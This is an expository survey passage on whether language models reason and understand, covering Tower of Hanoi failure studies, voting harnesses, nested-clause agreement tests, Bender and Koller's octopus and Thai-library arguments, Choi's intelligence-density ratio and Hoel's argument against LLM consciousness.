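A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly even if it has the rule. If it follows the right method but has a 1% chance of a slip at each move, it would solve a five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, a seven-disc puzzle 28% of the time, an eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time and a ten-disc puzzle almost never.

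Random slips do not explain all the mistakes. If a slip were equally likely at every move, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same point regardless of the number of discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also failed at a river-crossing puzzle after about four moves, although the solution needed only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are rarer on the web, so the models may have seen few examples of them. If so, familiarity matters as well as the number of moves. But the river puzzle also requires a search for the right move, whereas a simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi.

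Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models had run into limits on output, not reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for thirteen discs would need more than 80,000 tokens. Some models had written that they were stopping to avoid an overlong answer. Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the study had counted these cases as failures.

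Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admitted running too few trials for firm statistics.

In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river puzzles and the largest towers, but showed that output limits could not explain the main result. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen had also acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models misjudged how much they could write. Such a misjudgment might explain why an answer stops early, but not why it contains an illegal move near the beginning.

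A model that writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi can state a general procedure for solving it, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the model might be recalling it. An unfamiliar puzzle with an equally short solution would be a better test.

Shojaee and colleagues defended the ban on tools by citing Searle's Chinese Room, saying it shows that one can use tools effectively without really comprehending the problem. But by the same argument, a million perfect moves without tools would not show understanding either. A ban on tools helps to establish which part of a system solves the problem, but the Chinese Room gives no further reason for it.

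### A million moves without a mistake

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that does not write long chains of thought. They reduced how much it had to do at once, and gave it no calculator or code.

1. An ordinary program gives the model the solution method, the current position of the discs and the previous move.
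2. The model writes the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards any answer that is too long or has the wrong format.
4. It asks again until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. It passes the winning position to a fresh copy of the model, which has no record of earlier moves.

If mistakes are independent and occur once per thousand moves, the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without voting is about 1 in 10<sup>456</sup>. With voting, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time.

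The run shows that a small model can reliably apply the rule to positions it is very unlikely to have seen in training, since 20 discs have about 3.5 billion legal positions. It doesn't show that the model could find the rule or keep track of a million moves by itself, because the researchers supplied the method and the surrounding program stored the position, repeated the steps and counted the votes. The model's role is like that of the person in Searle's room, who follows instructions and relies on paper for memory.

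Voting removes random slips, but not mistakes that a model makes consistently. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, showed this with a puzzle in which two rows of checkers have to swap places. With *n* checkers on each side, it takes (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. The models again received the solution method and had no tools. They were rarely wrong at most positions, but at a few they were wrong more than half the time, so more votes there only made the wrong answer more likely to win. Working one move at a time, OpenAI's o4-mini could not get beyond 11 checkers a side, or 143 moves.

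Pushkin and Abbé found that the models often got a hard move right when they had to write the next eight moves instead of one, or when they started from an easier position a few moves earlier. With this change, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 checkers a side. The hard positions also differed from model to model, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle itself. The distinction between competence and performance is hard to apply here, because a model that seems to have a gap in its rule when it repeatedly gets a move wrong in one context can repeatedly get the same move right in another.

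Chance during training can also lead networks with the same design and training examples to handle larger puzzles differently. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained small models with a searchable external memory on towers of up to eight discs, then tested them on taller ones. The results varied greatly with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

### Clauses inside clauses

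Nested sentences offer a similar test in ordinary language. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised". The next word should be "was", not "were", because the subject is "report". A model that relied on the nearest plural noun would choose "were". The paper recommends comparing the probabilities a model gives the two verbs while varying the depth of nesting and whether each noun is singular or plural. Asking the model to finish the sentence freely is a poor test, since many verbs would be grammatical.

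*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) recounts how such tests changed researchers' view of language models. In 2022, several transformers almost always chose the right verb in short nested sentences, but did so less than half the time in long ones. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so something in the long sentences was misleading the models. People generally did better than the models on these sentences.

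But the human subjects had received instructions, and the models had not. When another researcher put two example sentences in the prompt, a large model did better than people on almost all the nested structures, and eight examples improved the results further. The two examples contained less information than the human instructions, so the model probably already had the ability and the first test did not reveal it, rather than learning English agreement from the examples. The model needed no tools, but it could consult every earlier word exactly, while a human reader has to remember them.

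Researchers also need to separate nesting depth from length. The string ()()() is as long as ((())), but only the second requires keeping track of several open brackets at once. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained small transformers on nested brackets and found that extra depth hurt performance more than extra length at the same depth. It also gives anecdotal evidence that leading models of the time could evaluate a long, shallow arithmetic expression but made mistakes on a deeper one with fewer terms. A system that writes out its steps or uses a calculator may avoid the problem, so testing one does not measure what the network can do in a single pass.

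### Proofs that a computer can check

Bie and colleagues note that models make mistakes in addition, yet have won medals in international mathematics competitions and helped to prove new results. People learn arithmetic before advanced mathematics, but models need not develop abilities in that order, so a model's failure at long addition is not good evidence that it cannot reason about harder subjects.

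New proofs are useful evidence because a model's training data could contain related theorems and techniques, but not proofs that did not yet exist. Bie and colleagues cite mathematicians who use language models to solve open problems. Programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a proof that passes does more than look convincing.

A system that finds a substantial proof in a reasonable time must be exploiting patterns in mathematics. Submitting every possible string to the checker would eventually turn up any proof that exists, without any grasp of mathematics, but a keyboard with 95 characters allows about 10<sup>1978</sup> strings of 1,000 characters, too many to try in a reasonable time. A correct proof does not by itself show whether the patterns the system used are general methods of reasoning, a very large stock of known techniques that it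 can recombine, or both.

A proof checker also gives a system a chance to correct mistakes that would go unnoticed in long addition. If a model gives only the answer to a hundred-digit sum, one unnoticed slip makes it wrong. When a checker rejects a faulty step in a proof, the system can try again, though it still has to come up with the proof itself.

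## From unlimited output to understanding, 2020 to 2026

A language model that proves a new theorem has done more than repeat its training text, but people who accept this still disagree about whether it understands the theorem. Some base their answer on how the model learned, and others on the kind of procedure it ended up with.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and *communicative intents*, the things speakers use the expressions to get across. These intents concern something outside language. For example, a listener who understands "Open the window!" works out from the words that the speaker wants a certain window open. Bender and Koller called the words themselves *form*,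 and claimed that a learner who sees only form has no way to find the intents that go with it.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

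The octopus may pass for B in small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that to messages that looked similar. A may well be satisfied, though Bender and Koller say that A is then supplying all of the reply's meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail the Turing test at this point.

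Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2. One response was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals", and the answers included seven, six, ten and five. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

The octopus story contains a prediction that a learner who has met only text will fail noticeably when someone needs help with something new. It also contains a judgement that such a learner does not understand, even when its replies are good. Later models have refuted the prediction. They give sensible advice about bears and sticks, although this is not a clean test, because companies also train chatbots on people's ratings and often on images, and Bender and Koller exempted systems with such extra information. Addition is a cleaner test. The models in which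 Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged along a coil had learned only by predicting text, and they get most two-digit additions right. A defender cannot explain this by saying that the models had far more text than the octopus, because Bender and Koller held that the amount of text makes no difference.

Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail for a reason that resembles Descartes's. Some colleagues had suggested that the octopus might keep producing good replies without learning any meaning. Bender and Koller answered that people constantly have new things to say about a changing world, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This generativity argument overlooks that the octopus could learn general procedures for turning one string into another, like those in Levesque's short book, without learning meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

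A defender can still say that the successes show how little understanding these tasks need. Researchers had begun, for example, to train systems to translate between two languages using separate texts in each, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would turn out that accurate translation does not require understanding. That is consistent, but if the octopus's failure with the bear would be evidence that it does not understand, success has to be at least some evidence that it does. Anyone who discounts the successes must therefore argue from how the system learned and stop appealing to what it cannot do.

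### A library full of Thai

Bender's later thought experiment does this. She asks people who cannot read Thai to imagine themselves in the National Library of Thailand, with all its books except those that contain pictures or writing in another language. She then asks whether they could learn to understand Thai there. In her lecture slides, Bender presents this as a 2023 update to the octopus thought experiment.

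With enough patience, you might learn which Thai characters and words tend to follow which, and eventually write a passable page. But it seems you still would not know which word means "rice". Bjarnason (2023), in *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand*, picked out Bender's conclusion that all a language model has is "knowledge of distribution of linguistic form".

Good replies to new questions do not count against this argument, because a reader who had mastered the patterns would be expected to produce them. The octopus was supposed to reveal its ignorance to A, but in the library only the reader knows that they do not understand. This makes the library more like Searle's room. However, Searle gives the person a finished rulebook, while Bender asks what someone could learn from text alone, so the objection that nobody could write the rulebook does not apply to her argument.

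The Thai library thought experiment has other weaknesses. Most of us probably would not learn Thai this way, but we read slowly and forget most of what we read, so our failure is weak evidence about a system that can take in the whole library. The reader might also learn something. A multiplication table is recognizable from its layout, and the pattern of products would reveal the ten digits. Seven words that always recur in the same order are probably the days of the week, and twelve are probably the months. Dates and quantities might then give clues to other words. McCarthy made a related argument, that a long text has very few sensible interpretations.

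Bender reasonably replies that the reader recognizes the days of the week only because they already know about weeks, while a language model begins training without any such knowledge to match the patterns against. Still, the example shows that text carries a good deal of information about its subject matter. Researchers still dispute whether a system that has only the text can connect that information to anything.

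### Connecting words to things

Philosophers and computer scientists call the connection between words and what they are about *grounding*. Bender and Koller did not rule out machines having it. They imagined training a model on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, then asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They called the test ridiculous because nothing in the training links the words to the pictures, and said that this was their point.

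Engineers have since supplied the link by attaching image-recognition networks to language models that had learned only from text. They trained only the connection and left the language model's weights unchanged. The combined system can describe pictures. Training the connection requires examples that pair pictures with words, so text alone was not enough. But the success of such a small addition suggests that the model had already arranged "dog", "cat" and "jump" in something like the right relations to one another.

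Many current systems have access to much more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses "LLM" broadly, to include models that process images, code and commands to tools, and defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt. This matters for another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on a public website but never shown what any program does. They said it could not learn to run programs, but granted that the code might include unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, and that these would provide partial grounding to a learner equipped to recognize them. A coding agent that runs programs and reads the error messages regularly gets such pairings of code and result. By Bender and Koller's own standard, the argument from text alone therefore does not settle what such an agent can learn.

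Giving a model camera input or error messages may not answer Searle's objection. He had already considered putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, and replied that the camera would only send the person in the room more symbols. Someone who accepts this reply will not think such input produces understanding, and needs a different explanation of how human eyes do better.

Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, restates the octopus argument and adds that the meaning "is not in the text" at all. She regards conversation as a joint activity in which each person must work out what the other intends. Suppose Ann wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks Bob if it is raining. Bob says yes. Ann replies that he evidently thinks she should take it, and Bob protests that he never said so. Both know what "yes" means in English, but they still have to settle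 what Bob meant by it.

Bender also rejects a comparison between language models and people who are blind or deafblind, which she found again in a comment by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* in February 2026. The comparison is meant to show that concepts do not depend on any particular sense. Bender objects that it demeans disabled people by likening them to something that is not human. The comparison shows that no single sense is necessary, but it leaves open whether a learner could do without all of them, because a person who can neither see nor hear still touches things, moves about and deals with other people.

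Choi agrees that grounding is not in the text but draws the opposite conclusion. Someone who has just watched a dog bark and a system that has never encountered a dog can both write "the dog barked", and the two strings are identical. Since people communicate through strings, Choi infers that meaning must be readable from the string alone. But a forged banknote is still a forgery even if it looks exactly like a real one. Similarly, two writers can produce the same sentence when only one of them understands it, so the sentence alone can't show whether its writer understands.

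### Working out Choi's ratio

Choi claims that any finite rulebook that passes the Turing test in Chinese must contain an algorithm for arithmetic, not a table. This is slightly too strong, because a native speaker would refuse to multiply two numbers of a million digits each, so the room could also refuse and still pass. The claim does hold for a rulebook that answers every arithmetic question.

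Choi measures how far a system goes beyond storing answers by dividing log *N* by *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can give to different inputs and *C* is the length of its complete description in bits. Choi calls this ratio *intelligence density*, and says a system "knows" a domain if the ratio grows without limit as the questions get longer.

For multiplication, there are 10<sup>2n</sup> pairs of numbers with up to *n* digits each. Choi counts one output per pair, so log<sub>2</sub> *N* is about 6.64*n*. A table needs an entry for every pair, and each answer has up to 2*n* digits, which take about 6.64*n* bits to store. The table's description is therefore about 6.64*n* × 10<sup>2n</sup> bits long. Dividing log<sub>2</sub> *N* by that length gives 1/10<sup>2n</sup>, or one divided by the number of entries.

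The written method needs only the table of single-digit products, which takes 700 bits, and rules for carrying and aligning digits, for which Choi allows another 100 bits. Its description is 800 bits long however large the numbers are, so its ratio is 6.64*n*/800.

| Digits in each number | Entries in the table | Ratio for the table | Ratio for the written method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
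| 2 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 0.083 |
| 100 | 10<sup>200</sup> | 10<sup>−200</sup> | 0.83 |

For single digits the table does slightly better, because the written method contains the same table plus some rules it hardly uses. From two digits on, the written method does better, by a margin that grows with each added digit. A hundred bits is a very small allowance for the rules, but a larger one would make little difference, since even a method with a description of 100,000 bits would overtake the table at two digits.

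Counting pairs overstates the number of different outputs, since 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 give the same answer. The 100 pairs of single digits have only 37 different products. The conclusion still holds, because multiplying every number by 1 already gives 10<sup>n</sup> different answers, so log<sub>2</sub> *N* is at least 3.32*n* and grows without limit.

Choi also applies the ratio to a machine like Block's. A table with a reply for every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>400</sup> entries and a ratio of about 10<sup>−400</sup>. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) takes a similar approach but does not combine everything in one number. It separates how well a system performs from how compact and reusable its internal organization is, and treats Turing's imitation game as mainly a test of performance.

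### How much "knowing" amounts to

Under Choi's definition, knowing addition requires a rule that works for numbers of any length. Every real exam has a longest question, so a large enough adding circuit could pass it without meeting that definition. Choi suggests asking a question too long for any plausible table of stored answers to cover, and checking whether each step follows from the last by a short, regular rule. This is a sensible way to detect a system that relies on such a table, but no finite test can show that the rule works at every length.

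Some odd programs also meet the definition. A program that repeats whatever anyone types is very short, and its outputs are as varied and as independent of one another as its inputs, so its ratio grows without limit. ELIZA, which builds many of its replies from the other person's words, would score well for the same reason. Choi could say that the first program knows how to copy, which is true and doesn't undermine the definition. But then much of the variety that the ratio measures comes from the questions, and a system can score well without doing anything very clever.

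Choi discusses a related case, a source of truly random symbols, which has a short description even though none of its outputs helps to predict another. Choi grants that it technically meets the condition and says that correctness has to decide the matter. But the ratio doesn't include correctness, and Choi calls a system with an ever-growing ratio and wrong answers "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer", not an unintelligent one. In practice, the definition needs a second test of whether the outputs are right, and nobody has a complete standard of rightness for conversation.

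Choi lists large language models among the systems that know, because their weights are fixed and their outputs unlimited. Choi gives no measurements to support this and leaves measuring real systems to future work. The errors that Bie and colleagues found in long additions and Qiao and colleagues' proof about fixed-precision transformers are less favourable evidence. On a strict reading of Choi's definition, such a transformer does not know arithmetic by itself. A system that combines it with a growing memory and simple tools might, and Choi does not count scratch paper as part of the description.

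Choi distinguishes knowing, the subject so far, from "understanding", which is the ability to construct a rule or change it for a new domain, and leaves understanding to later work. Choi says that in Searle's story, whoever wrote the rulebook had that ability. It is less clear who or what has it in the case of language models, because nobody wrote their rules.

Choi nevertheless claims to refute Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, at least where one can specify which outputs are correct. Choi equates meaning in such a domain with choosing and ordering the right operations to get correct outputs. If that is what meaning is, a program can have it. Searle would not accept this equation, since the person in his room also gets correct outputs by carrying out the right operations in the right order. Choi concedes that the account is a rival to Searle's on how symbols come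 to be about anything, and does not refute it on Searle's own terms.

### Swapping a model for a table

The American neuroscientist Erik Hoel also contrasts a table with a compact system, but his subject is consciousness. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), he argues that no scientifically useful theory could count today's language models as conscious, and concludes that they are not.

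His argument depends on how scientists test a theory of consciousness. A scientist uses the theory to predict what a subject is experiencing from facts about the subject's inner workings, such as a brain scan. The scientist also infers the experience from what the subject says or does. If the theory predicts that someone sees red and the person reports seeing green, that is evidence against the theory.

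Now replace a language model with a table that gives the same output for every input. Whatever scientists would infer from the model's outputs, they would infer from the table's. A theory can treat this pair in one of two ways:

- It calls the model conscious and the table not. Its prediction has changed while the evidence from behaviour has stayed the same, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Hoel counts the theory as falsified.
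- It calls both conscious. A table has almost no inner workings for a theory to use, so the prediction must rest on behaviour. The scientist's inference rests on behaviour too, so the two can never disagree and no experiment could refute the theory. Hoel calls such a theory trivial.

Hoel assumes that the true theory of consciousness is neither falsified nor trivial. It follows that, under that theory, the model is not conscious. He restricts the result to models whose weights stay fixed during use, such as the original GPT-4.

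The obvious reply is that no such table could exist. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, julianrdcosta calculated the table's size for Pythia-12B, a fairly small model with a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and a context window of 2,048. The model takes up about 40 gigabytes, while a table of its outputs would need about 1.8 × 10<sup>9641</sup> bytes. A scientist can infer something only from a system that produces outputs, and this table never will, so julianrdcosta argues that there is no second set of evidence to compare with the first.

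A commenter under the post, evidently Hoel, replies that a substitute does not have to be buildable. If physicists could describe a machine that would refute general relativity, they would still worry even if it was too big to build. Block gave much the same answer about his own machine, and it worked because he was attacking a definition. It works less well for Hoel's argument, which is about which theories evidence could refute, because scientists do not normally reject a theory over observations that nobody could ever make.

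The objection from size does not apply to another of Hoel's substitutes. *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious* lists three things that could be behind the chat window without changing a word of the conversation: a table, a network with a single very wide layer, and the shortest program that gives the same outputs. The shortest program is no larger than the model, so it would fit on the same computer, although there is no general method for finding it. But nobody feels that it is obviously mindless. A program that packs a huge range of good replies into the least possible space is just the kind of system that Block's critics would say has a mind.

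The argument also assumes that the same outputs are equally good evidence of consciousness whatever produces them, though in ordinary life we judge behavior partly by how it was produced. We stop admiring Jones's chess once we learn that he is copying two grandmasters' moves. Similarly, a scientist who discovered that a chatbot was reading its replies from a table could reasonably stop inferring anything from its reports of pain. The prediction and the inference would then change together, because of what the scientist had learned about the inside of the machine. Hoel tries to keep the inferences independent of any theory, which is a good rule for experiments but excludes this response from the start.

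Hoel has to explain why a table could not replace people too. He answers that people learn continually. Every experience changes the brain, so a person may answer the same question differently the second time, and he argues that a fixed table cannot imitate that. A language model seems to remember a conversation only because the system feeds the whole text back to it each time, so present models do differ from people in this way. But Block's machine also gives different replies to the same sentence at different points in a conversation, because it keeps track of its place in the tree. Hoel must therefore either accept that a table can learn or give an account of learning that requires more than a change in answers. He does not claim to have ruled out every possible substitute for a learning system, and he regards continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

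jacktlab, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that the proof works only if two established views are false. One is that consciousness is nothing over and above the causal role of whatever makes us report experiences and take in what we sense, just as temperature is whatever makes mercury expand and water boil. The other is that a non-physical mind acts on the body in ways that instruments could detect. Hoel excludes the first because it would leave no informative theory of consciousness, and jacktlab compares this to Victorian ghost-hunters who refuse to consider that there are no ghosts because ghost science would then have nothing to study. In a follow-up, jackmastermind, in *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, complains that Hoel never defines consciousness and takes it as a premise that lookup tables lack it.

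A commenter under the first post, again evidently Hoel, says that both views are extreme and that language models would not be conscious on either. The first view does not by itself support that conclusion. Someone who thinks consciousness is just a certain causal role can say that people fill that role, and must then look inside language models to see whether they do too.

In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) concedes that adding even a minimal form of learning during use would invalidate the earlier proof. He now proposes instead that engineers build systems to which as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply, with the lookup table as the extreme case. They might copy a large model into a shallower one, reuse stored results from inside the network, or replace some of its calculations with tables. He argues for this on moral grounds.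 Most people think that a being's interests matter because it is conscious, so a machine known not to be conscious could not suffer and would have no interest of its own in staying switched on.

However, using a few tables in a procedure such as long multiplication does not turn it into a lookup table. Hoel notes that several small tables joined together are not equivalent to one big one. The big table could never exist, so engineers can move a capable model only a short way towards it, and it is uncertain how much that would reduce the model's chances of being conscious.

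### Function and physical make-up

Most defenders of machine understanding are *functionalists*, who hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. As Hoel points out, a functionalist has to look at how a system works inside, unlike a behaviourist, though the two positions are often confused. A functionalist can therefore deny that Block's table understands anything while allowing that a language model with the same outputs might.

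Choi places the new definition in this tradition and goes further than many functionalists would. For Choi, a system's words are about something if it has a finite rule that produces correct and independent outputs over a domain. On this view, the meaning in a program's outputs is the same in kind as the meaning in a person's thoughts, and the six-line machine that adds 1 has thoughts about numbers. Functionalists who find that absurd can also require connections between abilities, which this machine lacks, but they then have to find such connections in actual models. The tracing of how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one stored sum in several kinds of text is a small piece of evidence for them.

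Bender and Koller agree with Searle that no understanding occurs anywhere in the room, and add an argument about learning that he did not need. Other critics of functionalism distinguish simulating a process from having it. A computer can simulate a storm without getting wet, and they think it can simulate understanding or experience without having either. Some of them stress that a machine with the right physical constitution might be conscious even if it is not alive, but that this would be due to its constitution and not its program.

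The comparison with storms is persuasive for anything that consists of physical effects, such as wetness, but it fails for arithmetic, because a simulated calculator really does give the sum. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like a storm or a sum. Critics of functionalism still cannot say which physical property would make the difference, and neither could Searle in 1990.

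Functionalists also have to decide which system they are talking about. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents a choice between the model, the larger system and its environment. It divides an agent into a language model and a *harness*, the ordinary code that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps its records. A functionalist might say that the whole agent can do something the model cannot, such as add long numbers reliably with the help of Python. Supporters of the systems reply similarly say that the room understands Chinese even though the person inside does not.
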